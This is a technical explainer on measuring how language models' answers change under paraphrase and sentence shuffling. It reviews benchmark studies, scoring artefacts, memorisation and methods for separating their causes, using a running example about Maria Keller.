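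Neither study shows that a model answers questions differently because a machine wrote the text, since Ardoin and colleagues trained a classifier for the purpose and Gisler and colleagues trained the model itself. But a test that compares human originals with machine paraphrases changes the type of writer as well as the wording. *Brittlebench* suggests that machine paraphrases may make questions easier, either because they standardise the language or because models do better on text like their own. If so, the machine's style hides some of the drop in performance caused by the new wording.

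*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) removes this confound by rewriting each text twice. The paper estimates how much a property such as positive sentiment raises the score given by a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. A language model rewrites a negative answer as positive, then rewrites the result back to negative. GPT-4o also corrected the typos in nearly every text it rewrote, so comparing the original with the first rewrite would mix the effects of sentiment and spelling. *RATE* therefore compares the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling and differ mainly in sentiment.

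The same idea works for the Keller text. Suppose a tester wants to know whether formal language makes a model less sure that she lost her job, and measures the log-odds of "yes":

| Version | Log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Original, in plain language | 2.0 |
| Rewritten in formal language | 1.4 |
| The formal version rewritten in plain language | 1.7 |

Comparing the first two rows gives a formality effect of −0.6, while comparing the two rewrites gives −0.3. The other −0.3 is the difference between the two plain versions and comes from passing the text through the rewriter.

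Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score regardless of the property under study. The first assumption can easily fail here. If formal rewrites tend to be longer than plain ones, the difference in length does not cancel, and the tester will count it as an effect of formality.

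A tester can apply the idea to ordinary paraphrases, which have no property to switch back, by comparing a paraphrase with a second paraphrase made from it. Both texts then carry the rewriter's style, so the flip rate between them measures sensitivity to wording within machine-written text. The second rewrite adds another chance for errors. If 95% of rewrites keep the meaning, only about 90% of texts keep it through two rewrites, so both rewrites need checking against the original.

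### Freezing and publishing the set

Two studies that report results for "synonyms" may have made different edits. Tran built the program *perturber* to prevent this. A researcher gives it a text, the name of an edit, its settings and a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices. The same four inputs always return the same text. Tran ran each of the 63 edits that use no language model 20 times on every test text with each of five seeds, and every repeat was identical. Researchers can combine edits by feeding the output of one into the next, but they need to record the order, which can change the result.

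The guarantee covers synonyms drawn from a dictionary but not paraphrases written by a language model. Tran excludes all 16 model-written edits from it because the same request can return a different text each time. Setting the model to always choose the most probable next word, as Chataigner and colleagues did, reduces this variation but doesn't help once the provider updates or withdraws the model.

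The only dependable record of a set of paraphrases is the texts themselves. A useful release contains the base texts, every candidate with its filter scores and human verdicts, the prompts, and the exact version of the rewriter and of each judge. Including the rejected candidates lets other researchers apply a looser or stricter filter and see whether the result changes. Since future models may train on anything public, a tester who plans to reuse the set should keep some of the pairs private.

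## What paraphrase tests have found

Most evidence about paraphrase comes from public benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. Two large studies that reworded several of these benchmarks both found lower scores, but their results differ on whether the models' ranking changed.

### Scores fall and most rankings hold

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on about 53,000 four-option questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and RACE, a set of English reading tests. The researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question five times and kept the answer options unchanged. Each model answered the original and all five paraphrases by giving the number of an option. The researchers always took the most probable answer, so random variation between runs did not affect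 the results.

The average model gave different answers to different wordings of 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. To measure the effect on scores, the researchers drew 1,000 random mixtures, each containing one of the six wordings of every question. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the originals than on the typical mixture, five scored about the same and one scored lower. These counts are a poor guide to the size of the drop. Each mixture averages over thousands of questions, so the mixtures' scores barely differ, and a fraction of a point is enough to put the original score outside their usual range. The paper's averages suggest a drop of roughly five points, from 59% on the originals to 54% on a paraphrase, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

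The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. It is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), which fits the view that robustness follows from competence. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to change their answers less. The researchers found this puzzling, but some small models may have chosen the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent. Six of them have almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, as they would if they answered this way.

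### Why the second study found unstable rankings

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* covers 23 models and three tasks: MMLU, 1,000 questions from SQuAD (finding the answer in a Wikipedia passage), and AMEGA (open questions about 20 clinical cases). Llama 3.3 70B made two sets of edits. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the grammar, for example from active to passive.

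| Task and score | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, grammar | τ, synonyms | τ, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in % | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, word overlap in % | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The researchers conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle, but both studies found stable rankings on MMLU. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how they measured stability. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* calls two rankings strictly equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for τ lies above 0.9. The 34-model study reports only τ itself. Judged by τ alone, SQuAD with synonyms would also pass.

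The spread of the scores matters even more. On MMLU, the 23 models ranged from 13% to 86%, so a drop of a few points could not reorder many of them. On SQuAD, 20 of the 23 had semantic similarity scores between 91.0 and 96.8. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th after the synonym edits, but the four models that overtook it had been at most 0.4 points behind on that score. SQuAD and AMEGA also had far fewer questions (1,000 and 135, against almost 16,000 for MMLU), so small differences between models were less certain even before the edits.

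Task complexity may still play a part, but these results can be explained without it. RACE also tests reading comprehension, and its ranking held in the 34-model study, where scores on it ran from 22% to 74%. To show that paraphrase itself unsettles a ranking, a tester could first measure how much the ranking changes between two random halves of the original questions.

### Are synonyms really worse than new grammar?

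On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy almost five times as much as changing the grammar, and the researchers infer that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on sentence structure. One of their examples casts doubt on this. In a question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, the rewriter changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". These changes replaced the names of theories with phrases that don't refer to any theory. The rewriter was told to keep technical terms, but the paper reports no human check of its output.

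On SQuAD, the rewriter had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and synonym edits lowered scores only slightly more than grammatical edits did. This is consistent with rewritten answer options causing much of the drop on MMLU, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Synonym edits can also change more of the text, since they can replace words throughout an item, while a change to the passive needs a sentence with a suitable subject and object. Without a control matched for the amount of editing, the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of edit from the effect of its size.

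A second claim from the same study is that larger models are less robust on MMLU, where the accuracy drop from synonyms rose with model size (a correlation of 0.84). But a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. When the drop is measured as a share of each model's advantage over the 25% that guessing would score, larger models were at least as stable as smaller ones. The drop was 24% for Qwen3 4B and 16% for Qwen3 235B, 21% for Llama 3.1 8B and 17% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 18% to 19% for the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

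### Memorised questions

Public benchmarks often end up in training data, so a model may do better on the original wording because it has seen that wording before. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza reports that two 7-billion-parameter models lost accuracy on reworded science questions from the ARC benchmark. He describes the loss as consistent with both memorised test items and shortcuts based on surface wording, which is fair because both would lead to a drop.

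The results of the 34-model study hint at memorisation. Older benchmarks have had more time to appear in training data, and more models tended to do better on the originals than on the paraphrases for these benchmarks. But the correlation between a benchmark's release date and the number of models that did better on the originals was only −0.33. With six benchmarks, it would have to reach about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

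A better clue is that average accuracy was the same on the first and fifth paraphrases, but higher on the originals than on most mixtures. If the original were just one wording among many, accuracy on it should be no higher than on the others. Memorisation would give the original an advantage, but so would information lost in paraphrasing, or question writers who write more clearly than GPT-4o mini.

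The absence of a drop doesn't rule out memorisation either, since a model can recall an answer from reworded text.

### Drops that come from the scoring

Some multiple-choice benchmarks measure the probability a model assigns to the full text of each option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable option as the model's answer. The model can then be marked wrong because the correct option is worded in an unfamiliar way, even if it has learned the fact that option expresses.

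Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured this effect by training models on the same content in different words. They trained a model with a billion parameters on English web text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. With ordinary scoring, the second model did 2.3 points worse on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 4.4 points worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short scene.

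Their alternative, ParaEval, adds about five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and scores each option by its most probable wording:

score of option *i* = the largest value of log *P*(wording *j* of option *i* | question) over all its wordings *j*.

The gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the second model moved 1.3 points ahead. The MMLU gap between models trained on English text and models trained on its Spanish translation also shrank, from 2.7–3.8 points to about half a point at all three sizes tested.

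Taking the largest value tests whether the model favours the right answer in at least one wording. Averaging over the wordings would give a higher score to a model that favours it in all of them. The English–Spanish gap on ARC-Easy was 0.3 points with the largest value and 4.8 points with the average.

In the paper, replacing only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase raised the small English model's accuracy by about eight points. Choosing the best of several wordings for only one option favours that option even if the model is guessing, so the gain doesn't show that ordinary scoring underestimates the model's knowledge by that much. When every option had the same advantage, the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell slightly, from 72.3% to 70.5%.

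Janeiro and colleagues reworded answers, not questions. The artefact they reported can't explain the drop in the 34-model study, because those models answered with an option number and the options stayed the same. The artefact is a risk in any test that scores the text of an answer.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model's answer may also change after a paraphrase because the model relied on particular words or because the paraphrase altered the meaning. In the Keller text, a model might answer yes only because "cleared her desk" often appears in stories about dismissals. Altered meaning matters most for strong models, as Faghih and colleagues showed by using a stricter judge.

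Each explanation predicts something that the others do not:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Memorised wording | The drop appears on public questions but not on new, unpublished ones of similar difficulty |
| Reliance on particular words | The drop appears on new questions too, exceeds that of a matched control, and disappears when the tester restores one phrase |
| Scoring | The drop disappears when the model answers by number, or when a grader judges the meaning of its answer |
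| Altered meaning | People who see only the paraphrase also give a different answer, and the drop disappears without the faulty pairs |

A drop in score can have several causes at once. If paraphrasing lowers a model's score by six points on public questions and by two on new ones, and people confirm that both sets of paraphrases are sound, memorisation could account for about four of the six points.

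### Paraphrases chosen because they cause failure

The two benchmark studies used whatever paraphrases the rewriter produced, so a drop in score estimates how often an ordinary rewording causes an error. Some researchers instead search for paraphrases that cause errors, which tests whether any exist.

*Hallucination-R1* trains a small rewriter for this purpose. In the first stage, it earns a reward for paraphrases that a judge model accepts as equivalent, and a larger one if they also differ from each other. In the second stage, a paraphrase earns nothing unless it also makes another model answer a factual question wrongly. The researchers then tested a range of models, using only questions that each had first answered correctly. Some results on TruthfulQA:

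| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

As with strict scores, the last column depends on the number of attempts.

These figures also lack a baseline from a neutral prompt. The researchers compared their rewriter with ordinary language models, but they told all of them, in the same prompt, to write paraphrases that "expose weaknesses of the QA model" and suggested double negatives and archaic language. Given this prompt, DeepSeek-V3 without the rewriter's training made Qwen2.5 7B fail on 50.8% of the questions after one paraphrase, more than the trained rewriter did. The prompt may therefore account for much of the effect.

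Faulty paraphrases could account for much of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate. The judge accepted 87.5% of the rewriter's single paraphrases on TruthfulQA, while human raters accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. If that sample is representative, at least 5% of the paraphrases the judge accepted were faulty. That is close to GPT-5's failure rate, although a faulty paraphrase does not always lead to a wrong answer.

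Training on searched paraphrases can also make a model more consistent without teaching it more facts. One test gave Qwen3 8B factual questions in up to eight wordings each, using paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3. After the training, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%.

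*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a search for small edits to MMLU questions that change one target model's answers but not those of several reference models. Each of the three models targeted lost between 38 and 44 percentage points of accuracy, while the reference models lost at most 4. Models not used in the search lost at most 10.

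Altered meaning is probably not the main cause, because these uninvolved models should have lost far more if most of the edits had changed the correct answer. Some edits did damage technical terms, especially the edits that worked on Qwen3.5 9B. Gemma 3 12B was more often vulnerable to near-synonyms and changes in formality or capitalization. Anyone who can choose the edits can therefore make one model look much worse than its rivals.

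### The strongest recent models

The benchmark studies tested models from 2025 and earlier. The closest evidence on the best current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts come in families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

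The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a prompt family, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

A drop of this size can occur without any special sensitivity to variation. If a model answers each prompt correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer four in a row correctly 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time.

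The combined score also can't show why a model fails. Take two invented models, and suppose that a family counts only if the model gets all four prompts right on one attempt each:

- Model A has a 96.3% chance of getting any prompt right, whatever the variant. It passes 0.963⁴ = 86% of the families.
- Model B always gets all four prompts right in 86% of the families. In each of the others, it always fails on one particular variant. Its accuracy on a single try is 1 − 0.14/4 = 96.5%.

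The two models have almost the same scores on both measures, but Model A fails at random, while Model B's failures depend only on the variant. Running the same prompt several times would distinguish them, because only Model A's answers would change.

Even Model B's failures may not come from wording. A variant with different objects or a new layout may be harder, and 73% of all wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. Kelly and colleagues also picked questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the error rates are not estimates for everyday use. To measure sensitivity to paraphrase alone, a tester would keep the picture and the correct answer fixed, change only the question's wording, and subtract the noise floor.

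### When the style is the evidence

All the tests so far concern facts that a good paraphrase preserves. But if a model is inferring who wrote a text, paraphrasing removes the evidence.

Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, trained a separate classifier for each of 25 people who wrote film reviews, business reviews or blog posts. Each classifier judged whether that person had written a given text. The best type of classifier, built on the language model BERT, had an average F1 of 0.94. F1 combines the share of the person's texts that the classifier found with the share of the texts it attributed to them that were theirs. F1 fell to 0.50 after Llama 3.1 8B paraphrased the texts and to 0.63 after GPT-4 did.

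The averages hide large differences between authors:

| Author | Original | Llama paraphrase | GPT-4 paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnoopyStyle (film reviews) | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Nogodnomas (film reviews) | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Hitchcoc (film reviews) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Bkoganbing (film reviews) | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The classifiers' task is to recognise a way of writing, and the rewriters had instructions to hide the author's identity while keeping the meaning, so this drop is not evidence that the classifiers are fragile. For the same reason, it is a poor estimate of the effect of a neutral paraphrase. Shokri and colleagues didn't check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so Llama's stronger effect may partly reflect lost content.

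In a paraphrase test, the cases where performance does not drop are more informative. If a classifier still recognises Hitchcoc after a paraphrase, it is using something the paraphrase preserved, perhaps a structural habit or just the author's favourite subjects. A tester could check whether it relies on subject matter by using texts by other people on the same subjects.

A question about content makes a good control. If a model reads a paraphrase of the Keller text and can no longer tell who wrote it, but still concludes that Keller lost her job over the figures, then the paraphrase removed evidence of the author and kept the evidence about Keller. If both answers change, the paraphrase may have damaged the content as well.

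### When a few letters should change the answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a difference in meaning between two texts with nearly identical wording. Tests that use only paraphrases can't reveal this mistake.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested for this with moral judgments. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. They then collected new ratings from people and from several models. Below are the average ratings for five scenarios, where negative numbers mean that the action is immoral:

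| Edit | People, before → after | GPT-4o mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator door before an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Always pays off debts before buying "things for themselves" → "food for their children" | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| "Broke" → "took" the hand of a wounded combatant to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
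| Copied a classmate's "answer sheet on a makeup" → "notes about the" final exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first three rows, people changed their judgment completely, but GPT-4o mini's rating barely moved. In the last two, the model's rating changed slightly more than people's did. GPT-4o mini therefore responded unevenly to small edits. It is a small model from 2024, and a current model may do much better.

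A model may have kept its rating in the first row because it treated "shave" as a misspelling of "shame", which would be a defensible reason. Asking it to explain why the person cut off the beard would help to settle this, but a misspelling can't explain the mosquito example.

The human ratings show which way the model's rating should move and roughly how far, which neither the edit nor the original label could show. For the beard scenario, people's average rose by 3.42 points and the model's by 0.08, or 2% of the expected change. For the wounded combatant, the model's change was 118% of the expected change. This measure requires enough raters, because people disagree about odd scenarios. The ratings of the edited beard scenario had a standard deviation of 2.26, so even with 50 raters the average would be uncertain by about 0.6 points in either direction.

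## Shuffling the order of sentences

To shuffle a text, the tester splits it into sentences, puts them in a random order and joins them again, without altering anything inside a sentence. The four sentences of the Keller text have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, one of which is the original. Here is another:

> By Friday she had cleared her desk. He asked her to sign them anyway. On Monday Maria Keller told her manager at Halvor Foods that the figures were wrong. She refused.

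"She", "he" and "them" now come before the people and things they refer to. The departure comes before the dispute that explains it, and the refusal no longer follows directly from the request.

Most readers could still work out the story. "Monday" and "Friday" show that the complaint came before the departure, which rules out half of the 24 orders. The figures must be mentioned before "them", and the request must come before the refusal. Only three orders meet these conditions. They differ in whether Keller cleared her desk before the request, between the request and the refusal, or after both. To conclude that she cleared it after both, a reader has to know that managers rarely ask for signatures from people who have already left.

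### How far the sentences have moved

Kendall's τ, which the benchmark studies used to compare rankings of models, can also measure how thoroughly a text has changed its order:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs of sentences that have swapped order ÷ all pairs of sentences).

It averages 0 over all possible orders. It doesn't record whether a sentence still follows the one it followed before, which often decides what a pronoun means. A tester should therefore count the preserved neighbours as well. With the sentences of the Keller text numbered 1 to 4:

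| New order | τ | Neighbouring pairs kept (of 3) | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.67 | 0 | Keller refuses before her manager asks her to sign |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.00 | 2 | The dispute reads normally, but the names come last |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | −0.33 | 2 | The text opens with an unexplained refusal |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1.00 | 0 | Every effect comes before its cause |

The order with the highest τ may do the most damage. If Keller refuses something and her manager then asks her to sign, a reader can't tell whether she signed.

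A random shuffle sometimes leaves much of the original order intact. It returns the original order one time in 24 for four sentences and half the time for two. On average it also keeps just under one pair of neighbouring sentences together, whatever the length of the text. That is a quarter of the pairs in the Keller text but a negligible share of those in a long report. Word shuffling has the same weakness. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that short sentences often keep some of their original word pairs after a random shuffle, and that this is partly why models trained on shuffled text had learned something about normal word order.

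### Paragraphs and partial shuffles

When a text has several paragraphs, the tester has to decide whether sentences can move between them. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and keeps the paragraphs in order, which preserves the text's overall progression. If a text has only one sentence, the method shuffles its words instead. That suits the detection of machine-written text, but a test of sentence order should leave out single-sentence texts.

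They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words of a text. After shuffling, the perplexities of machine-written texts spread out more than those of human-written ones. Shuffling may therefore affect base texts written by a language model differently from those written by people.

A milder option is to swap the two halves of the text. In a text of 20 sentences this gives a τ of −0.05, about the same as an average random shuffle, but 18 of the 19 neighbouring pairs stay together. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) used this edit on descriptions of 202 children with suspected appendicitis, to avoid the incoherence of a full shuffle. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 74.8% at baseline to 62.4% on the swapped descriptions. The number of appendicitis cases it missed rose from 17 to 19, and the accuracy figures imply that its false alarms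 rose from 34 to 57.

Sentence order may not explain the whole drop. A caption describes the baseline as structured input, so the models may have read tables in the baseline and shuffled narratives in the test. A language model wrote the narratives from the tables, and a manual check of 31 narratives found at least one missing, vague or wrong fact in 17. Without results for the same narratives in their original order, nobody can separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of replacing tables with narratives.

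### Intact, reversed and shuffled context

Sentence shuffling, word shuffling and sentence reversal remove different information from a text. Sentence shuffling changes the order of the sentences but leaves each one intact. Word shuffling breaks up the sentences, so a reader can no longer tell who did what to whom. Sentence reversal puts the sentences in the opposite order but keeps each one next to its original neighbours.

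Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, compared all three with intact text. The study measured how well Llama 3.1 8B predicted a 30-token passage from the middle of each document after reading up to 1,024 tokens of the preceding text. The benefit of each kind of order shrank with distance, roughly following a straight line on a log-log plot. A steeper slope means the benefit fades faster.

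| Comparison | What it isolates | Slope | Benefit left at ten times the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact minus reversed | Forward rather than backward order | −1.44 ± 0.48 | 4% |
| Intact minus sentence-shuffled | The sequence of the sentences | −1.26 ± 0.01 | 5% |
| Sentence-shuffled minus token-shuffled | Whole sentences, in any order | −0.78 ± 0.24 | 17% |

The last column follows from the slopes. The ranges show how much the slope varied between eight text collections in six languages. For reversal, they are too wide to say that its effect fades faster than the effect of shuffling. The first two benefits were close to zero beyond about 100 tokens, while the benefit of whole sentences reached much further back. So a model reading a long report may lose little when distant sentences change places. The whole Keller text is shorter than 100 tokens, so it falls in the range where sentence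 order helps.

The labels in the table are slightly oversimplified. Shuffling and reversal also move the most recent sentences away from the passage the model has to predict, so part of the loss comes from the added distance. A text can also become harder for a model to predict without changing the model's answer to a question about it.

Barenholtz also used shuffled tokens to test whether one random order per text is enough. The average result across all the collections was the same with one order as with 20, but results for single collections could differ a lot. For Finnish literary prose, a straight line explained 55% of the variation with one order and 97% with 20. Testers who want a result for one text or a small set should therefore average over several orders per text. The orders still count as repeated measurements of one base text when calculating the standard error.

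### Earlier results on scrambled text

A model may do badly on shuffled text because information is missing, or only because it has rarely seen such text. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two by training a new model on each kind of altered text, so that the alteration was no longer unfamiliar. They used small models with the design of GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia. Each model read 512 extra tokens of earlier text, and the researchers calculated how much of the benefit the alteration removed:

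share removed = (error with altered text − error with intact text) ÷ (error without the extra text − error with intact text).

Shuffling the sentences of the earlier text removed 17% of what these models gained from it for the next 256 tokens and 14% for the 256 after that, so most of the benefit remained. Shuffling all the words removed 41% and 84%, respectively.

The researchers then tried the alterations on a model trained only on normal text. Sentence shuffling again had a small effect, but deleting words did much more harm than before. At long range, a model trained on only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the earlier text had predicted slightly better than one trained on the full text, so the harm from deleting words must have come largely from giving the ordinary model unfamiliar input.

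*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) provides early evidence on how shuffling affects inferences about what people mean. In one story, Dan breaks his mother's vase and tells her, "The dog knocked it over." The model has to choose why he said so. In the scrambled version, Dan blames the dog first, and the vase falls before he brushes against it. After the researchers scrambled the sentences or even the words, the three best models, all from 2022, kept reasonable accuracy on most tasks, but not on metaphor.

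In another test the researchers removed the stories and kept only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, white lies and evasive replies, and less for metaphors and indirect requests. So the models did use the stories about irony and lies, even though they could manage with the sentences in the wrong order. Metaphors need less context. "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" makes sense on its own. Scrambling the words breaks up that sentence, while removing the story leaves it whole, which may explain why metaphor was the exception. The researchers didn't give the scrambled stories to people, so we don't know how much accuracy a careful reader would have lost.

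How much accuracy a model keeps after word shuffling depends heavily on the test set. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compared MNLI and ANLI, two test sets in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Under several kinds of word-level corruption, open-weight models kept 47–70% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool models. Shuffling the words widened the gap between the two sets. A model can look more robust when more of the questions can be answered from a few telling words.

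### Where current models stand

Most recent tests use logic problems, because their premises can appear in any order without changing the answer. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of 4 to 1,024 people by stating who stood in front of whom, then asked models about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. When every premise was also reworded, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", accuracy fell by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

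Both versions were already in random order, so this shows only that one random order is about as good as another. A random order may still be worse than a helpful one, as Chen and colleagues found in their arithmetic test. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) summarizes their finding by saying that models do best when the premises come in the order the reasoning needs.

Longer reasoning removes most of the remaining instability. When Jiang and Zhai changed the order and some of the wording, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning and in 99.4% at high reasoning effort. With 2,048 people in the line, agreement at high effort was only 67%, although these problems also differed in how they presented the premises.

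Order can matter even less when the model receives a finished chain of reasoning and only has to extract the answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), shuffling the lines of such chains did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 on graduate-level science questions. A finished chain often states its result, and a model can find that line wherever it ends up.

Other tests do find order effects, though reordering sometimes improves performance. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that clause order affected performance on every type of problem tested. Shuffling helped on one type, perhaps because grouping related clauses had led the models to settle on a wrong structure too early. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested older models and swapped only two premises. On one kind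 of inference, the swap raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

Most of the evidence on current models comes from puzzles, in which each premise makes sense on its own. We can infer little from it about stories, where pronouns and causal links depend on the previous sentence.

### When the score does not drop

If a model answers yes to the Keller question in all 24 orders, it may have ignored the order, the question may be answerable without it, or the model may have reconstructed the original order.

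A tester can check for the first with a text in which only the order determines the answer:

> Maria Keller complained about the figures. Maria Keller lost her bonus.

Suppose one sentence of a text reports a complaint and the next reports that Keller lost her bonus. Most readers will say that the complaint probably caused the loss. If we swap the sentences, the loss comes first, so the complaint can't have caused it. A model that gives the same answer for both versions is ignoring sentence order, at least in texts like this one.

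A model can clearly register the order and still give the same answer, so stable answers alone are poor evidence that it ignores order. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models 100 problems, each in the same 50 orders. Tao measured how far apart the models' average internal activity was for different orders, compared with the variation between problems in the same order. The models that solved more of the problems also distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86 in three versions of the task. The weakest correlation was no longer significant after allowing for model size (*p* = 0.078), and a correlation can't show that the models used the order information they had registered.

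The tester can check whether the model needed the order by removing most of the text. If the model still answers yes when given only the question and the sentence "By Friday she had cleared her desk", it did not need the order of the other sentences. If it also answers yes to the question alone, it did not need any of the text.

The third possibility, reconstruction, depends on how well models can sort shuffled sentences. Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, asked several models to do exactly that. These are some of the results for GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort:

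| Texts | Whole order restored | Sentences in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday short stories (ROC) | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| Abstracts of language-processing papers (AAN) | 66.3% | 78.7% |
| Stories told about photographs (SIND) | 35.0% | 58.2% |
| Film plots | 23.0% | 40.1% |
| Abstracts of research grants (NSF) | 17.8% | 35.5% |

The ROC stories have five sentences, so guessing would put fewer than 1% of them back in order. Reconstruction is therefore a realistic explanation for a text like Keller's, which has two weekdays and a clear chain of events. It is much less likely for a film plot, unless the question can be answered from only part of the order. Short texts can also be hard to reorder. The photograph stories have five sentences too, but these describe one picture after another and often give few clues to which came first.

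These percentages may be too high for this purpose because the texts are public and a model may remember some of them. They may also be too low, since a text can have several sensible orders but only the original counts as correct. Stronger models have appeared since. Most importantly, a model that can sort sentences on request may not do so when it answers a question about them.

A tester can check whether a model's accuracy on shuffled texts is linked to its ability to restore their original order. In a separate conversation, the tester asks the model to put each shuffled text back in order, then compares the drop in accuracy on the texts it sorted correctly with the drop on the others. If neither group shows a drop, the model probably didn't need to reconstruct the full order. If only the correctly sorted texts show no drop, reconstruction becomes more plausible, although those texts may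 simply be easier. The tester can also delete clues to the order, such as "On Monday" and "By Friday", from both the original and shuffled versions and see whether a drop appears.

### When the score drops

In a story, broken reference is the first thing to rule out. The tester replaces each pronoun with a name or noun *before* shuffling, so that "He asked her to sign them anyway" becomes "The manager asked Maria Keller to sign the figures anyway". This is a new base text, and it needs its own score in the original order. Invented results for a set of such stories might look like this:

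| Version | Original order | Shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns as written | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Pronouns replaced | 81% | 77% | 4 points |

Broken reference would then account for up to 8 of the 12 points, but perhaps fewer, because names and nouns also make the original order easier to reconstruct.

The remaining 4 points could come from the position of the evidence. Shuffling may move the decisive sentence from the end of the text, next to the question, to somewhere in the middle. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) tested the effect of position with passages made of hints whose meaning doesn't depend on their order. The models, which were deliberately small, still relied more on earlier sentences. For ordinary stories, a tester can shuffle each text several ways and compare accuracy when the decisive sentence comes first, in the middle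 and last.

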